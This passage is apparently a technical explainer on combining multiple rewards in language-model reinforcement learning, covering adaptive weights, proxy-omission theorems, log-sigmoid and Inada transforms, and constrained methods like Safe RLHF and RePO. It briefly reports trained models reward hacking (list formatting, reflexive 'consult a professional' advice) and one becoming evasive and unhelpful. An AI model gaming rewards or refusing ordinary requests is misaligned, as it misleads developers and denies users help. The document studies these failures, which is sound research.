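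AMRP also treats the objective with the lowest average score as the most urgent, which makes sense only if the scores are comparable in level. Suppose a model passes a safety check 97% of the time, and its helpfulness score averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If neither score is changing, the default settings for maths give safety a weight of about 0.27 and helpfulness about 1.73, even if the remaining 3% of replies are dangerous. A developer can multiply the weights by fixed priorities, but safety would need more than six times the priority of helpfulness for their weights to be equal. Yuan and colleagues did not test safety training, and they warn that adaptive weighting is no substitute for safety constraints.

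### Interference across methods and models

Adaptive weights are one of many ways to combine objectives, and Lu and Jiang compared nine established ones. Five combine the rewards, including a fixed equal-weight sum and several rules that adjust the weights. The other four combine the separate *gradients*, the directions in which each objective would change the model. Lu and Jiang count an objective as suffering interference if it meets two conditions:

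- It falls from its peak by more than its usual step-to-step noise and by more than 15% of the range it has covered.
- At least one other objective improves after that peak.

They trained three small models on maths using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, with each of the nine methods and one of their own. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. The model mattered more than the method. Eighteen of the 19 cases were on two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was the fixed sum on Qwen3-1.7B. With GRPO, interference occurred in 21 of 30 runs, and again all but one were on the Qwen2.5 models.

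Reinforcement learning can be unstable with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained a Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone. It ended at 53.5% accuracy, 5.9 points below its peak. When trained on the sum of accuracy, clarity and conciseness, it ended at 35.9%, 14.1 points below its peak, and its average response had shrunk from 989 tokens to 113. Most of the decline therefore came from training on the objectives together. Even so, the model trained on the sum was far better at maths than at the start, when its accuracy was 2%.

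The conciseness reward probably made the problem worse. It is 1 if a response is shorter than the average response so far in training, and 0 otherwise. As responses get shorter, that average falls, so unlike Yuan and colleagues' length reward, this one keeps favoring further cuts.

Lu and Jiang use the covariance rule to explain interference. The rule predicts that an objective will decline when its covariance with the total is negative. The table compares this prediction with the results under the fixed sum, and its last column gives the share of training prompts on which the covariance was negative. The first three falls are measured from the objective's peak, and the last is measured from its starting value.

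| Task | Objective | Fall | Negative covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Accuracy | 0.14 | under 1% |
| Short programs | Share passing all tests | 0.14 | 0% |
| News summaries | Coverage of the reference summary | 0.19 | 2% |
| Following instructions | Helpfulness (a word count, capped at 150) | 0.04 | 42% |

The covariance predicted only the smallest of the four declines. Coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, yet on average its covariance with the total was slightly positive. Lu and Jiang attribute such misses to the rule describing only a single step. Another possible reason is that the rule treats each prompt separately, while a real model that learns to be brief on one prompt tends to be brief on others.

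For longer runs they use a condition from optimisation theory called the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality:

½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ(V* − V).

V is the expected total on a prompt, V* is its maximum and ∇V is its gradient. If μ is positive, the gradient can vanish only when the total is at its maximum, so training cannot stall below it. The value of μ that Lu and Jiang derive is small when the model rarely writes the best answer. This fits the lock-in account, and it might explain why the problem is worse in some models than in others. But the derivation gives only sufficient conditions for avoiding a stall, and μ takes too much computation to find for a real language model. Even a large μ would not prevent a lopsided result, because V measures only the total and not how it is split among the objectives.

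### A controller based on covariance

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal drops below a target. If c̄ is a running average of that covariance, c* the target and η a step size, each update multiplies the weight by

exp(η · max(0, c* − c̄)).

COVER never lowers a weight directly, but an objective's share of the total shrinks when other weights grow. If every covariance meets its target, the method is an ordinary weighted sum.

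On the maths task, with a covariance target of 0.40 for accuracy, accuracy fell 10.1 points from its peak, compared with 14.9 under the fixed sum, and ended at 43.5% instead of 35.8%. Responses were longer, and the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Accuracy's covariance was usually between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached the target, so accuracy's weight rose at every step and ended at 74% of the total. In this experiment, COVER therefore worked like a schedule that steadily increases the weight on accuracy. Lu and Jiang did not test such a schedule, or a fixed weight of 74%, on this task.

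COVER also reduced the fall on the programming task from 14.1 points to 9.0, but it did not stop coverage from collapsing in the summaries. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, while COVER raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. That share eventually reached 68%, but coverage still ended at 0.053. On a 7-billion-parameter model, only a low target of 0.10 reliably helped.

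A low covariance can also mean that an objective has levelled off or has no room to improve. In a safety experiment, COVER raised the weight of a harmlessness score from 0.33 to 2.25 even though the score stayed at 0.999. AMRP, by contrast, tends to lower the weight of a score that is already high. The experiment is weak evidence about protecting safety, because the harmlessness score came from a classifier that detects toxic language, not compliance with dangerous requests.

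### Objectives missing from the sum

Reweighting can't protect an objective that has no reward. The translation model that switched to simplified English is an example, since neither of its rewards directly checked the language.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an agent whose objective omits some of what a person values. In the model, each state of the world s has L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. The agent maximises a *proxy*, a stand-in for U that depends on only some of the attributes. Resources are limited, so the agent can reach only states where C(s) ≤ 0, and the constraint function C also rises with every attribute. U, C and the proxy are continuous, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.

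The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" states that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can go below zero, the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), and the proxy is the sum of the first two. If the system shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, true utility rises from 16 to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then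 falls to 14.1 at (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0). The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, and the early rise in true utility could easily persuade a developer that the proxy works. The proxy fails because it omits two attributes, not because it adds them up, since true utility is also a sum.

The second theorem shows that maximising any such proxy eventually drives true utility below any chosen level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. It assumes *compactness*, which *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to the paper, loosely explains as the idea that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Without compactness, the theorem's guarantee fails.

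Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the assumption is too weak to guarantee harm, because a floor under the omitted attributes may stop their decline early. In his example, someone values happiness x and beauty y equally but maximises only happiness, and can reach any non-negative x and y with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The final total is about 4.25, which is lower than the starting total of 6 at (3, 3) but higher than the 4 at (2, 2). Neth also considers the assumption too strong, because compactness excludes any utility with a lower limit, although a proxy can do serious damage even when such a limit exists.

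If an omitted quality can be scored from 0 to 1 and the developer's utility depends only on such scores, the loss has a limit and the second theorem doesn't apply. The first theorem still allows the omitted quality to fall to zero, which could mean a dangerous reply. But it assumes that sacrificing some of the omitted quality always allows more of a rewarded one. That may be true of warnings, since leaving one out can make a reply clearer, but getting a dose wrong doesn't make a reply any clearer. The theorem also assumes that optimisation runs to completion, which a KL penalty or early stopping prevents.

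*Avoiding the Midas Touch* suggests holding omitted attributes at their starting values, or letting a person revise the proxy at regular intervals. A revised proxy should include whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of resources. If the agent doesn't waste resources or reduce omitted attributes needlessly, small improvements in this proxy also improve true utility. This may stop being true further from the starting point, so the person has to keep revising the proxy.

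### Detecting a collapse

A developer can catch many collapses by logging each reward separately. In Yuan and colleagues' run, the drop in accuracy is obvious when accuracy is graphed on its own but can't be seen in the total. The drop took five steps, so checking every fifty would be too slow. Saving copies of the model also helps, because an objective that has collapsed may not recover when its weight is raised.

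Lu and Jiang's definition of interference can serve as an alarm, but its threshold, a loss of 15% of a reward's earlier gain, is loose for safety. If a safety score has risen from 0.20 to 0.99, the alarm doesn't trigger until the score falls below about 0.87. A fixed minimum for each reward is safer.

The mean can also rise while the worst replies get worse. If every reply starts at 0.80 on safety, and 95% improve to 0.83 while the other 5% fall to 0.30, the mean rises to 0.804 but the average of the lowest 5% drops to 0.30. That average doesn't help with pass-or-fail scores, since it is zero whenever at least 5% of replies fail. For those scores, the developer can log the failure rate for each type of prompt.

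It is also useful to track the share of outputs with each reward profile, or combination of passes and failures. Yuan and colleagues tracked the share of answers that were wrong but passed on format and length. If accuracy and format both average 0.5, half the answers may pass both tests and half neither, or every answer may pass exactly one. Only the second case suggests that the model is trading one reward for the other, but the averages are the same in both. Three pass-or-fail rewards give only eight profiles to track, and a developer can divide continuous scores into acceptable and unacceptable.

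Each reward's covariance with the total takes little compute to calculate and can give an early warning. It should be calculated among answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. A negative value is a reason to look closer, but a positive one doesn't rule out a problem, as the summaries showed. The covariance also tends to be close to zero while the worse answers are still rare, and again once they make up almost all of the answers.

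When comparing saved models, the developer can check both the total and the reward that is lowest relative to its own acceptable minimum. In Yuan and colleagues' results, if all three criteria have the same minimum, ranking models by their lowest reward puts AMRP first and the fixed sum third, while ranking them by the plain average puts the fixed sum above AMRP.

These logs don't cover objectives that have no reward. To monitor those, the developer needs tests that aren't used in training and people who read samples of the output. Response length is also worth logging, even when no reward depends on it, because answers became much shorter during the collapses in maths, programming and summarisation.

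## Curving each reward before adding it

Rescaling and whitening leave the objectives as perfect substitutes because both steps are linear. A developer can change that by passing each reward through a concave function before adding it, meaning a function that rises steeply at low values and flattens out at high ones. If u is such a function, the total is

R = w₁u(r₁) + … + wₙu(rₙ),

and the number of units of rᵢ that make up for losing a small unit of rⱼ is

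(wⱼ/wᵢ) · u′(rⱼ)/u′(rᵢ),

where u′ is the slope of u. As rⱼ falls its slope rises, so each further loss takes more of rᵢ to offset. The curved rewards are still perfect substitutes for one another, but the raw rewards no longer are.

The logarithm is the simplest case. Its slope at r is 1/r, so with equal weights the exchange rate is rᵢ/rⱼ. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so it ranks outputs the same way as the product of their rewards. The painkiller replies A, B, C and D get log totals of −0.67, −0.92, −0.69 and −0.71, so the balanced reply A ranks first. For any member of the CES family except the minimum, a suitable curve gives the same ranking.

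This changes what the model learns. Suppose again that it starts out writing A, B and C equally often and receives the ideal KL-penalised update with β = 0.1. Under the raw sum it ends up writing C 58% of the time, and average safety falls by 0.024. Under the sum of logarithms it writes A 53% of the time, C 42% and B 5%, and average safety rises by 0.089.

Curving also limits how far gains on some prompts can offset losses on others. In the earlier example, safety improves slightly on ninety everyday prompts and falls sharply on ten about medication. Average safety rises, but if every prompt starts at 0.80, the average logarithm of safety falls by 0.015.

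Curving doesn't help with a pass-or-fail reward. Such a reward takes only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so curving it only changes its weight. If all of a developer's rewards are pass-or-fail, she still has a weighted sum, whatever function she applies to each.

### Choosing the zero point

Adding a constant to every score never changes which output ranks first under a plain sum, but it can under a sum of logarithms. If the developer adds 0.13 or more to each of the painkiller scores before taking logarithms, C overtakes A. A larger constant makes the logarithm closer to a straight line over the range of the scores, so the ranking it produces comes closer to that of the plain sum.

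A rubric score has a usable zero, which means the answer met none of the criteria. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the developer adds a small constant to the score before taking the logarithm, and the size of the constant determines how heavily a zero is penalized. A fall from 1 to 0 lowers the curved reward by 4.6 if the constant is 0.01, and by 9.2 if it is 0.0001. Bradley-Terry scores are harder to curve because they can be negative and include an arbitrary offset that can differ from prompt to prompt, so the developer has to choose a reference point first.

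The group average is a poor reference because it hides failures that every reply shares. Curving the standardised scores afterwards can't recover that information, and curving before standardising doesn't help either when all the replies have the same safety score.

### Being good on every property

Wang and colleagues derive both a curve and a reference point from a statement of what training is for. Their ideal model writes what the starting model would write if someone kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, that model produces response y with a probability proportional to

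π_ref(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β),

where the exponent lets the developer choose how strongly to favour good responses (β = 1 gives the exact rule). The ideal KL-penalised update for a reward u makes the probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β). The two expressions match if u(y) = ln P(good | y), so the reward should be the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

A response counts as good if a judge would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), which gives

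u = ln σ(r − r_ref).

The arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores for a prompt appears in both r and r_ref, so it cancels.

With several objectives, the goal is a response that is good on every property. If the judgements on different properties are independent, the probability of passing all of them is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

u = ln σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + … + ln σ(rₙ − rₙ_ref).

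So Wang and colleagues still add rewards, but the sum now represents a logical "and". The independence assumption requires only that, for any given response, a judgement that it is helpful doesn't change the probability that it will be judged harmless. Helpful responses can still be more harmful on average.

If one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%, their raw scores add up to the same total. After the transformation, their totals are −0.21 and −0.81. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the balanced response against the lopsided one by 0.81/0.446, or about 1.8. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 395.

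Assuming independence hardly affects this comparison. Whatever the correlation between the judgements, the first response passes both between 80% and 90% of the time, and the second between 44% and 45%, so the ratio stays between about 1.8 and 2.0. The assumption matters more when the probabilities are near 50%. If a response has a 50% chance of passing each judgement, its chance of passing both can be anywhere from 0 to 50%, but the formula always gives 25%. If two rewards measure the same quality, the formula counts it twice, just as a raw sum does.

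The slope of ln σ(r − r_ref) is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the probability that the response fails to beat the reference. The exchange rate between two properties is therefore the ratio of their failure probabilities. For the lopsided response, with failure probabilities of 55% and 1%, a small gain in score on the weak property adds as much to the total as a gain 55 times larger on the strong one. The transform also flattens a single reward at high scores. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's relative probability by about 10 under the raw score and by 1.01 under the transformed one.

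### Testing the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, on Anthropic's public data about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward models were much smaller, with 220 million parameters each. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses. A predictor trained on 64 sampled responses per prompt estimated this percentile for each prompt.

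When training used one objective at a time, the transformed reward beat the raw reward at every distance from the starting model. This held under two evaluators: a larger reward model not used in training, and a prompted PaLM 2 model that compared pairs of responses. The transformed reward produced fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones. It also reduced two habits that the raw rewards had encouraged: formatting answers as lists, which made them seem helpful, and telling users to consult a professional, which made the answers seem harmless.

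They then trained on both objectives together and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw sum. The transformed sum did better again, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-k sampling, which draws up to 191 responses and keeps the one with the highest total. Best-of-k sampling involves no training, so the improvement there must come from how the total ranks responses. Wang and colleagues likewise credit the "and" effect for the gains in models that had moved only a little from their starting point, and reduced reward hacking for the larger gains in models that had moved further.

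These combined tests measured success by the share of responses that beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum is designed to maximise nearly the same thing, so the tests show that the method achieves its stated goal, but not that users would prefer the results. The evaluator was also trained on the same preference data as the rewards, and may share some of their errors.

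An ablation on helpfulness confirms that the reference point matters. Subtracting the reference without curving changed nothing, as expected. Curving with a reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward. A reference that is too low makes the curve flatten before the response is good, and one that is too high leaves the curve almost straight.

Changing a reference can shift the balance between objectives, as a weight would. For example, suppose two responses have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (2, 0) and (1, 0.9). With both references at 0, the transformed totals are −0.82 and −0.65, so the second response wins. Raising the helpfulness reference to 2 changes the totals to −1.39 and −1.65, and the first wins. In their combined experiments, Wang and colleagues set the references from the starting model's median or 75th percentile instead of weighting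 the terms. A weight on a transformed reward can be interpreted, although they see no clear meaning in one. A weight of 2 on harmlessness squares its probability, which amounts to requiring two independent judges to approve the response.

GRPO may remove part of the benefit. The flattened curve is meant to reduce the effort spent on prompts where every response is already good, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group. Two responses with pass probabilities of 99% and 99.9% therefore get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, the same as two responses with 9% and 90%. The curve still affects the ranking within a group, but not how much each group counts.

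### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues take their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a well-behaved utility function for a good such as bread. More bread is always better, each extra piece adds less than the last, the value of an extra piece shrinks towards zero as the supply grows, and it becomes infinite as the supply runs out. Their Inada Reward Transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty slope b and a curvature γ:

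- if r ≤ τ, the transformed reward is b(r − τ);
- if r > τ, it is ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1.

Setting b = 1 and γ = 0 only subtracts τ from the reward. Despite the name, the function doesn't satisfy the last Inada condition, because its slope below the threshold stays at b no matter how low the score goes.

The ranking of the painkiller replies depends on the threshold. With b = 2, γ = 1 and a threshold of 0.7 on every score, the totals are 0.29 for A, 0.12 for C and 0.26 for D, so A comes first. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 puts C's safety score exactly at the threshold, and C wins with 0.81 to A's 0.79. The logarithm has little effect on scores this small. With the threshold at 0.7, A would beat C even without the logarithm, because C's shortfall in safety counts double.

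Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and also used it as the basis for the two reward models. The preference data were the same as in the log-sigmoid experiments. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the raw helpfulness reward to it. They chose b = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 by searching over a small set of values. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, then compared the resulting model's responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum.

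The first row of the table gives the result for the selected settings, and the other two give the results without the steeper penalty and without the curvature. Win rates exclude ties.

| Harmlessness transformation | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2, γ = 1 | 0.75 | 55% | 0.52 | 19% |
| b = 1, γ = 1 (no steeper penalty) | 0.88 | 82% | 0.07 | 45% |
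| b = 2, γ = 0 (no curvature) | 0.65 | 52% | 0.60 | 16% |

The win rate of 0.75 excludes ties, and it falls to 0.61 if each tie counts as half a win. The grader found the transformed model more harmless in about 34% of comparisons and less harmless in about 11%. The version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop reports the same results.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the steeper penalty. Without any curvature, the reward simply doubles the weight on harmlessness whenever harmlessness is below the threshold, and the two win rates still average 0.625, compared with 0.635 for the selected settings. The comparison was with an equal-weight sum, so it doesn't show whether a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness would have done as well.

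The result without the steeper penalty is hard to explain. With b = 1 and γ = 1, the model became evasive, and its helpfulness win rate fell to 0.07. One would expect a more helpful and less harmless model, because a unit of harmlessness is never worth more than in the plain sum and is worth less above the threshold. The reported standard errors, at most about 0.01, are roughly what 2,000 test comparisons would produce alone, so they probably don't include differences between training runs. Repeating each run would show whether the result was due to chance.

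Other reasons for caution are that the only grader was a model from the same family as the one in training, and that the baseline was weak. When asked for ideas about food and culture, the model trained on the plain sum wished the user well, added a smiley and then repeated that it was not a doctor. A milder baseline, for instance one with a stronger KL penalty, might have left less to improve. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that their 2-billion-parameter model is far smaller than current models, and that the results were somewhat sensitive to the settings.

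They describe a fixed, empirically chosen threshold as more principled and scalable than a reference for each prompt. The log-sigmoid ablation is evidence against this, since a fixed threshold of zero did worse than no transformation. Zero has no fixed meaning as a Bradley-Terry score, and an acceptable response to one prompt could get the same score as a bad response to another. Their search found a threshold that worked on average for one pair of reward models, and a developer with different reward models would have to search again.

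### How much compensation remains

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness both start at their reference points, and harmlessness falls. The table shows how far helpfulness has to rise to keep the total the same. The Inada rows use b = 2 and γ = 1.

| Aggregator | Harmlessness falls by 0.5 | by 1 | by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Log-sigmoid on both | 0.67 | 2.6 | impossible |
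| Inada on harmlessness only | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Inada on both | 1.7 | 6.4 | 54 |

Under the log-sigmoid, a reward that starts at its reference can add at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however high it goes. That is enough to offset a fall in the other property's pass probability from 50% to 25%, or 1.1 points of score. In general, raising one property's pass probability from p to 1 offsets multiplying another's by p. If helpfulness and harmlessness both start at 90%, perfect helpfulness can offset a fall in harmlessness only as far as 81%. With raw scores, a high enough helpfulness score could offset a fall to 10%.

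That protection weakens as the number of rewards grows. If five properties start at 90%, raising four of them to 100% can offset a fall in the fifth to 59%. With twenty properties, raising nineteen to 100% can offset a fall in the last to 12%. Properties that start far below their references can also offset larger drops because they have more room to improve. Raising one from 5% to 100% can offset a twentyfold drop in another.

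With a logarithm, the Inada transformation puts no upper limit on how much a surplus can add. But if the developer transforms both rewards, the surplus needed to offset a shortfall grows exponentially with the size of the shortfall. A shortfall of one unit subtracts 2, and adding 2 back takes a surplus of e² − 1, or about 6.4 units. A curvature γ above 1 would limit how much a surplus can add. With γ = 2, a surplus can never add more than 1, so it can't fully offset a shortfall of half a unit.

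The experiment, however, transformed only harmlessness. When harmlessness is below its threshold, the total is 2 × harmlessness + helpfulness, plus a constant. Two units of helpfulness then make up for one unit of harmlessness, however low harmlessness falls, so the objectives remain perfect substitutes in the range where a developer would most want protection. To limit this compensation, she needs to flatten the helpfulness reward as well as steepen the harmlessness reward.

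Transforming both rewards doesn't help much when both are far below the threshold, because both functions are straight or nearly straight there. Suppose one response scores 5 below the reference on each property, and another scores 7 below on one and 3 below on the other. Their log-sigmoid totals are −10.01 and −10.05, and their Inada totals are both −20. If both scores started at their references, moving two points from one property to the other would lower the total by 0.87 under the log-sigmoid and 2.90 under Inada. In the near-linear region, the log-sigmoid total has the same weakness as a plain sum, since a gain in one score nearly offsets an equal loss in the other. In terms of probabilities, though, keeping the total constant still requires the chance of passing one test to double whenever the other halves.

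This matters most early in training and on hard prompts, where a model is likely to fail on several objectives at once. A high reference, such as the 85th percentile, also makes such failures more common, because most of the starting model's responses fall below it.

A curve that keeps getting steeper as scores fall would fix the problem. Researchers had earlier designed loss-averse functions of this kind for simple agents in small grid worlds. One of them is ln(x + 1) for a positive score x and 1 − e^(−x) for a negative one. With this function, the response at (−5, −5) totals about −295 and the one at (−7, −3) about −1,115, so the first clearly ranks higher. But a single score of −7 now contributes almost −1,100 to the total, and if that score is a reward model error, the error can dominate the update. The function is also very sensitive to units. On a scale twice as wide, the same score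 would be −14 and contribute about −1.2 million.

Separate curves also can't represent interactions between objectives, such as clarity that is worth something only in a correct answer.

### Training on a product

Zhu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the square root of the product of user welfare and model welfare, and compared this with training on an equal-weight sum of the two. Both measures run from 0 to 1 and have a true zero, so the zero-point problem doesn't arise. The tasks were maths, writing, ambiguous questions, and a set of harmful and harmless requests called WildGuard.

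| Task | User welfare, sum | User welfare, product | Model welfare, sum | Model welfare, product | Mean of both, sum | Mean of both, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.459 | 0.514 |
| Writing | 0.397 | 0.465 | 0.780 | 0.753 | 0.589 | 0.609 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.816 | 0.708 | 0.736 |
| WildGuard | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.712 | 0.723 |

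Training on the product mostly raised user welfare, which was the lower of the two, as the product's changing exchange rate would suggest. At the product-trained model's averages on maths, a unit of user welfare is worth about 1.5 units of model welfare. But a better ranking of responses may not explain all of the improvement. In the last two columns, the product-trained model also has a higher equal-weight mean on all four tasks, so it did better even by the standard of the sum. Training on the sum must have stopped short of the best model for that sum, perhaps because the product is easier to learn from or because of chance differences between runs.

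The main measure in Zhu and colleagues, "social welfare", is the same product they used in training, which favours the product-trained model. On answer quality, a more independent measure, that model also scored higher than the sum-trained model on every task, including maths (0.498 to 0.419). The largest gap was on WildGuard, 0.980 to 0.609, but a separate analysis of behaviour on that set found accuracies of 97% and 94%. In a user study, three annotators gave the product-trained model an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a model trained only to imitate good answers. The study did not include the sum-trained model, so it provides little evidence about the choice of aggregator.

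### Curving before or after averaging

All the methods so far curve each response's scores, and training then averages the results. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) averages first and then curves. It starts from power means, another name for the CES family, and applies one to the model's average rewards, each minus a KL penalty.

Their reason is computational. A developer who has a separate model for each objective can get the best model for any weighted sum without further training. She raises each model's output probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. This shortcut fails for other power means, so Xiong and Singh define a target set, which contains every list of average rewards whose power mean reaches a chosen level, and try to bring the model's averages as close to it as possible. Moving the averages in a given direction is a weighted-sum problem,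 so they can solve the task as a series of such problems. Suppose a model averages 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the target is at least 0.6 on both. The nearest point in the target set is (0.9, 0.6), so the next sum puts all its weight on safety.

The method needs non-negative rewards, and Xiong and Singh set the arbitrary additive constant in Bradley-Terry rewards by assuming that a known base model averages the same value C on every objective. The choice of C affects how the method trades one objective against another. Suppose a trained model gains 2 points on helpfulness and loses 1 on harmlessness. With C = 2, its averages are 4 and 1, so a unit of harmlessness is worth 4 units of helpfulness in the equal-weight product. With C = 10, the averages are 12 and 9, and a unit of harmlessness is worth 1.33 units of helpfulness.

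Curving after averaging can also favour a different model than curving before it. The earlier mixture of 35% C and 65% D has a higher average on every objective than a model that always writes reply A. Curving after averaging favours the mixture, whose averages have a product of 0.535, compared with 0.512 for A. Curving before averaging favours A, whose average log total is −0.67, compared with −0.71 for the mixture. This happens because a concave function of each response's score penalises variation between responses, while a function of the averages does not depend on that variation.

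The difference also shows up in each training step. For a small step, improving a curved function of the averages is the same as improving a weighted sum whose weights are the function's current slopes. If safety averages 0.5 and clarity averages 0.9, a sum of logarithms gives safety a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1.11. A small gain in safety then counts 1.8 times as much as an equal gain in clarity for every response in that step, including a dangerous one with a safety score of 0.1. The objectives are therefore perfect substitutes within the step, as they are under adaptive weights, and the ratio changes only when the averages do. If each response's scores were curved first, a small gain in safety for the dangerous response would count nine times as much as an equal gain in clarity, assuming its clarity is 0.9. A developer who is worried about individual bad replies needs to curve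 the scores first, even though this gives up the shortcut of combining ready-made models.

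## Floors, gates and worst-case rules in place of free trade-offs

Curving the rewards makes a low score harder to offset, but a large enough gain elsewhere can often still offset it. A developer can limit this offsetting more directly. The simplest way is to set a minimum for one objective and maximise the rest.

### A floor and its multiplier

Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model whose average safety is at least f. If J_h(π) and J_s(π) are a model's average helpfulness and safety, her problem is to maximise

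J_h(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to J_s(π) ≥ f.

The Lagrangian method replaces the floor with a term whose size λ ≥ 0 can change:

L(π, λ) = J_h(π) + λ(J_s(π) − f) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Imagine an opponent who picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the model is below the floor, the opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising λ. If the model meets the floor, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the original objective. Choosing the model that does best against this opponent therefore solves the original problem. The KL-penalised objective is concave in the model's output probabilities and the floor is linear in them, so as long as some model exceeds the floor, it makes no difference which side chooses first. We can then fix λ and look for the best model. With λ fixed, λf is a constant, and what remains is

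E[r_h + λr_s] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

So a floor on an average turns out to be a weighted sum. The developer chooses the level of safety, and training searches for the weight that achieves it, usually by alternating updates to the model with the step

λ ← max(0, λ + η(f − J_s)),

where η is a step size. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that this reduces a search over all possible models to a search for one number, and uses the result to apply a safety limit when a model generates its answers. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes the general case as a single sum, with fixed weights on the objectives that may be traded and an adjustable multiplier on each objective that has a floor.

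In the painkiller example, suppose the model starts out writing A, B, C and D equally often, and the developer maximises correctness plus clarity with a floor of 0.8 on average safety and β = 0.1. Average safety is 0.45 at λ = 0, rises to 0.62 at λ = 1, and reaches the floor at about λ = 1.34. The model then writes A 24% of the time, B 6%, C 23% and D 47%. Although the average meets the floor, 29% of replies score 0.5 or less on safety. Weakening the KL penalty increases that share. As β approaches 0, the model writes C 40% of the time and D 60%, and never writes A.

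A floor of 0.8 on each reply gives a different result. It rules out B and C, and A then beats D on correctness plus clarity.

A floor also doesn't reward safety above it. If a model starts with an average safety score of 0.95 and the floor is 0.8, λ falls to zero and training can lower the average to 0.8 for small gains in helpfulness. The developer should therefore set the floor at the level she wants, not the lowest she could tolerate. If she sets it higher than the model can reach, λ keeps rising until the safety term outweighs everything else.

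### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to language models. Annotators ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One model learned a helpfulness reward and another a *cost*, which is higher for more harmful replies.

A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Dai and colleagues get one by imagining a borderline reply with a cost of zero. They treat replies labeled "unsafe" as more harmful than this reply and replies labeled "safe" as less harmful, so the fitted model tends to give unsafe replies positive costs and safe replies negative ones.

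Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero, but they considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, human evaluators judged the model both more helpful and less harmful. Dai and colleagues also report that their method balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting did. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many later papers adopted the same limit on the average because it makes training feasible.

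A limit on average cost still lets safe replies offset unsafe ones. RePO, the method in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, addresses this by replacing each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. For example, two replies with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero. RePO changes the −10 to 0, so the average becomes 2.5 and exceeds the limit. In each batch, safe replies train the model on helpfulness alone, while unsafe replies train it on (helpfulness − λ × cost) / (1 + λ).

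*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reverses these steps. It averages the costs first and penalises the average only if it is positive, so the penalty in this example is zero. The paper argues that a limit on every response would mean optimising against the single worst violation, which is brittle. RePO avoids some of that problem because it averages the violations instead of tracking the largest. But no method can strictly enforce a limit on every response, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string. RePO's multiplier λ also has no natural level at which to settle, because in its formula any remaining violation raises λ and nothing lowers it. Developers can expect RePO to reduce unsafe replies, but not to eliminate them.

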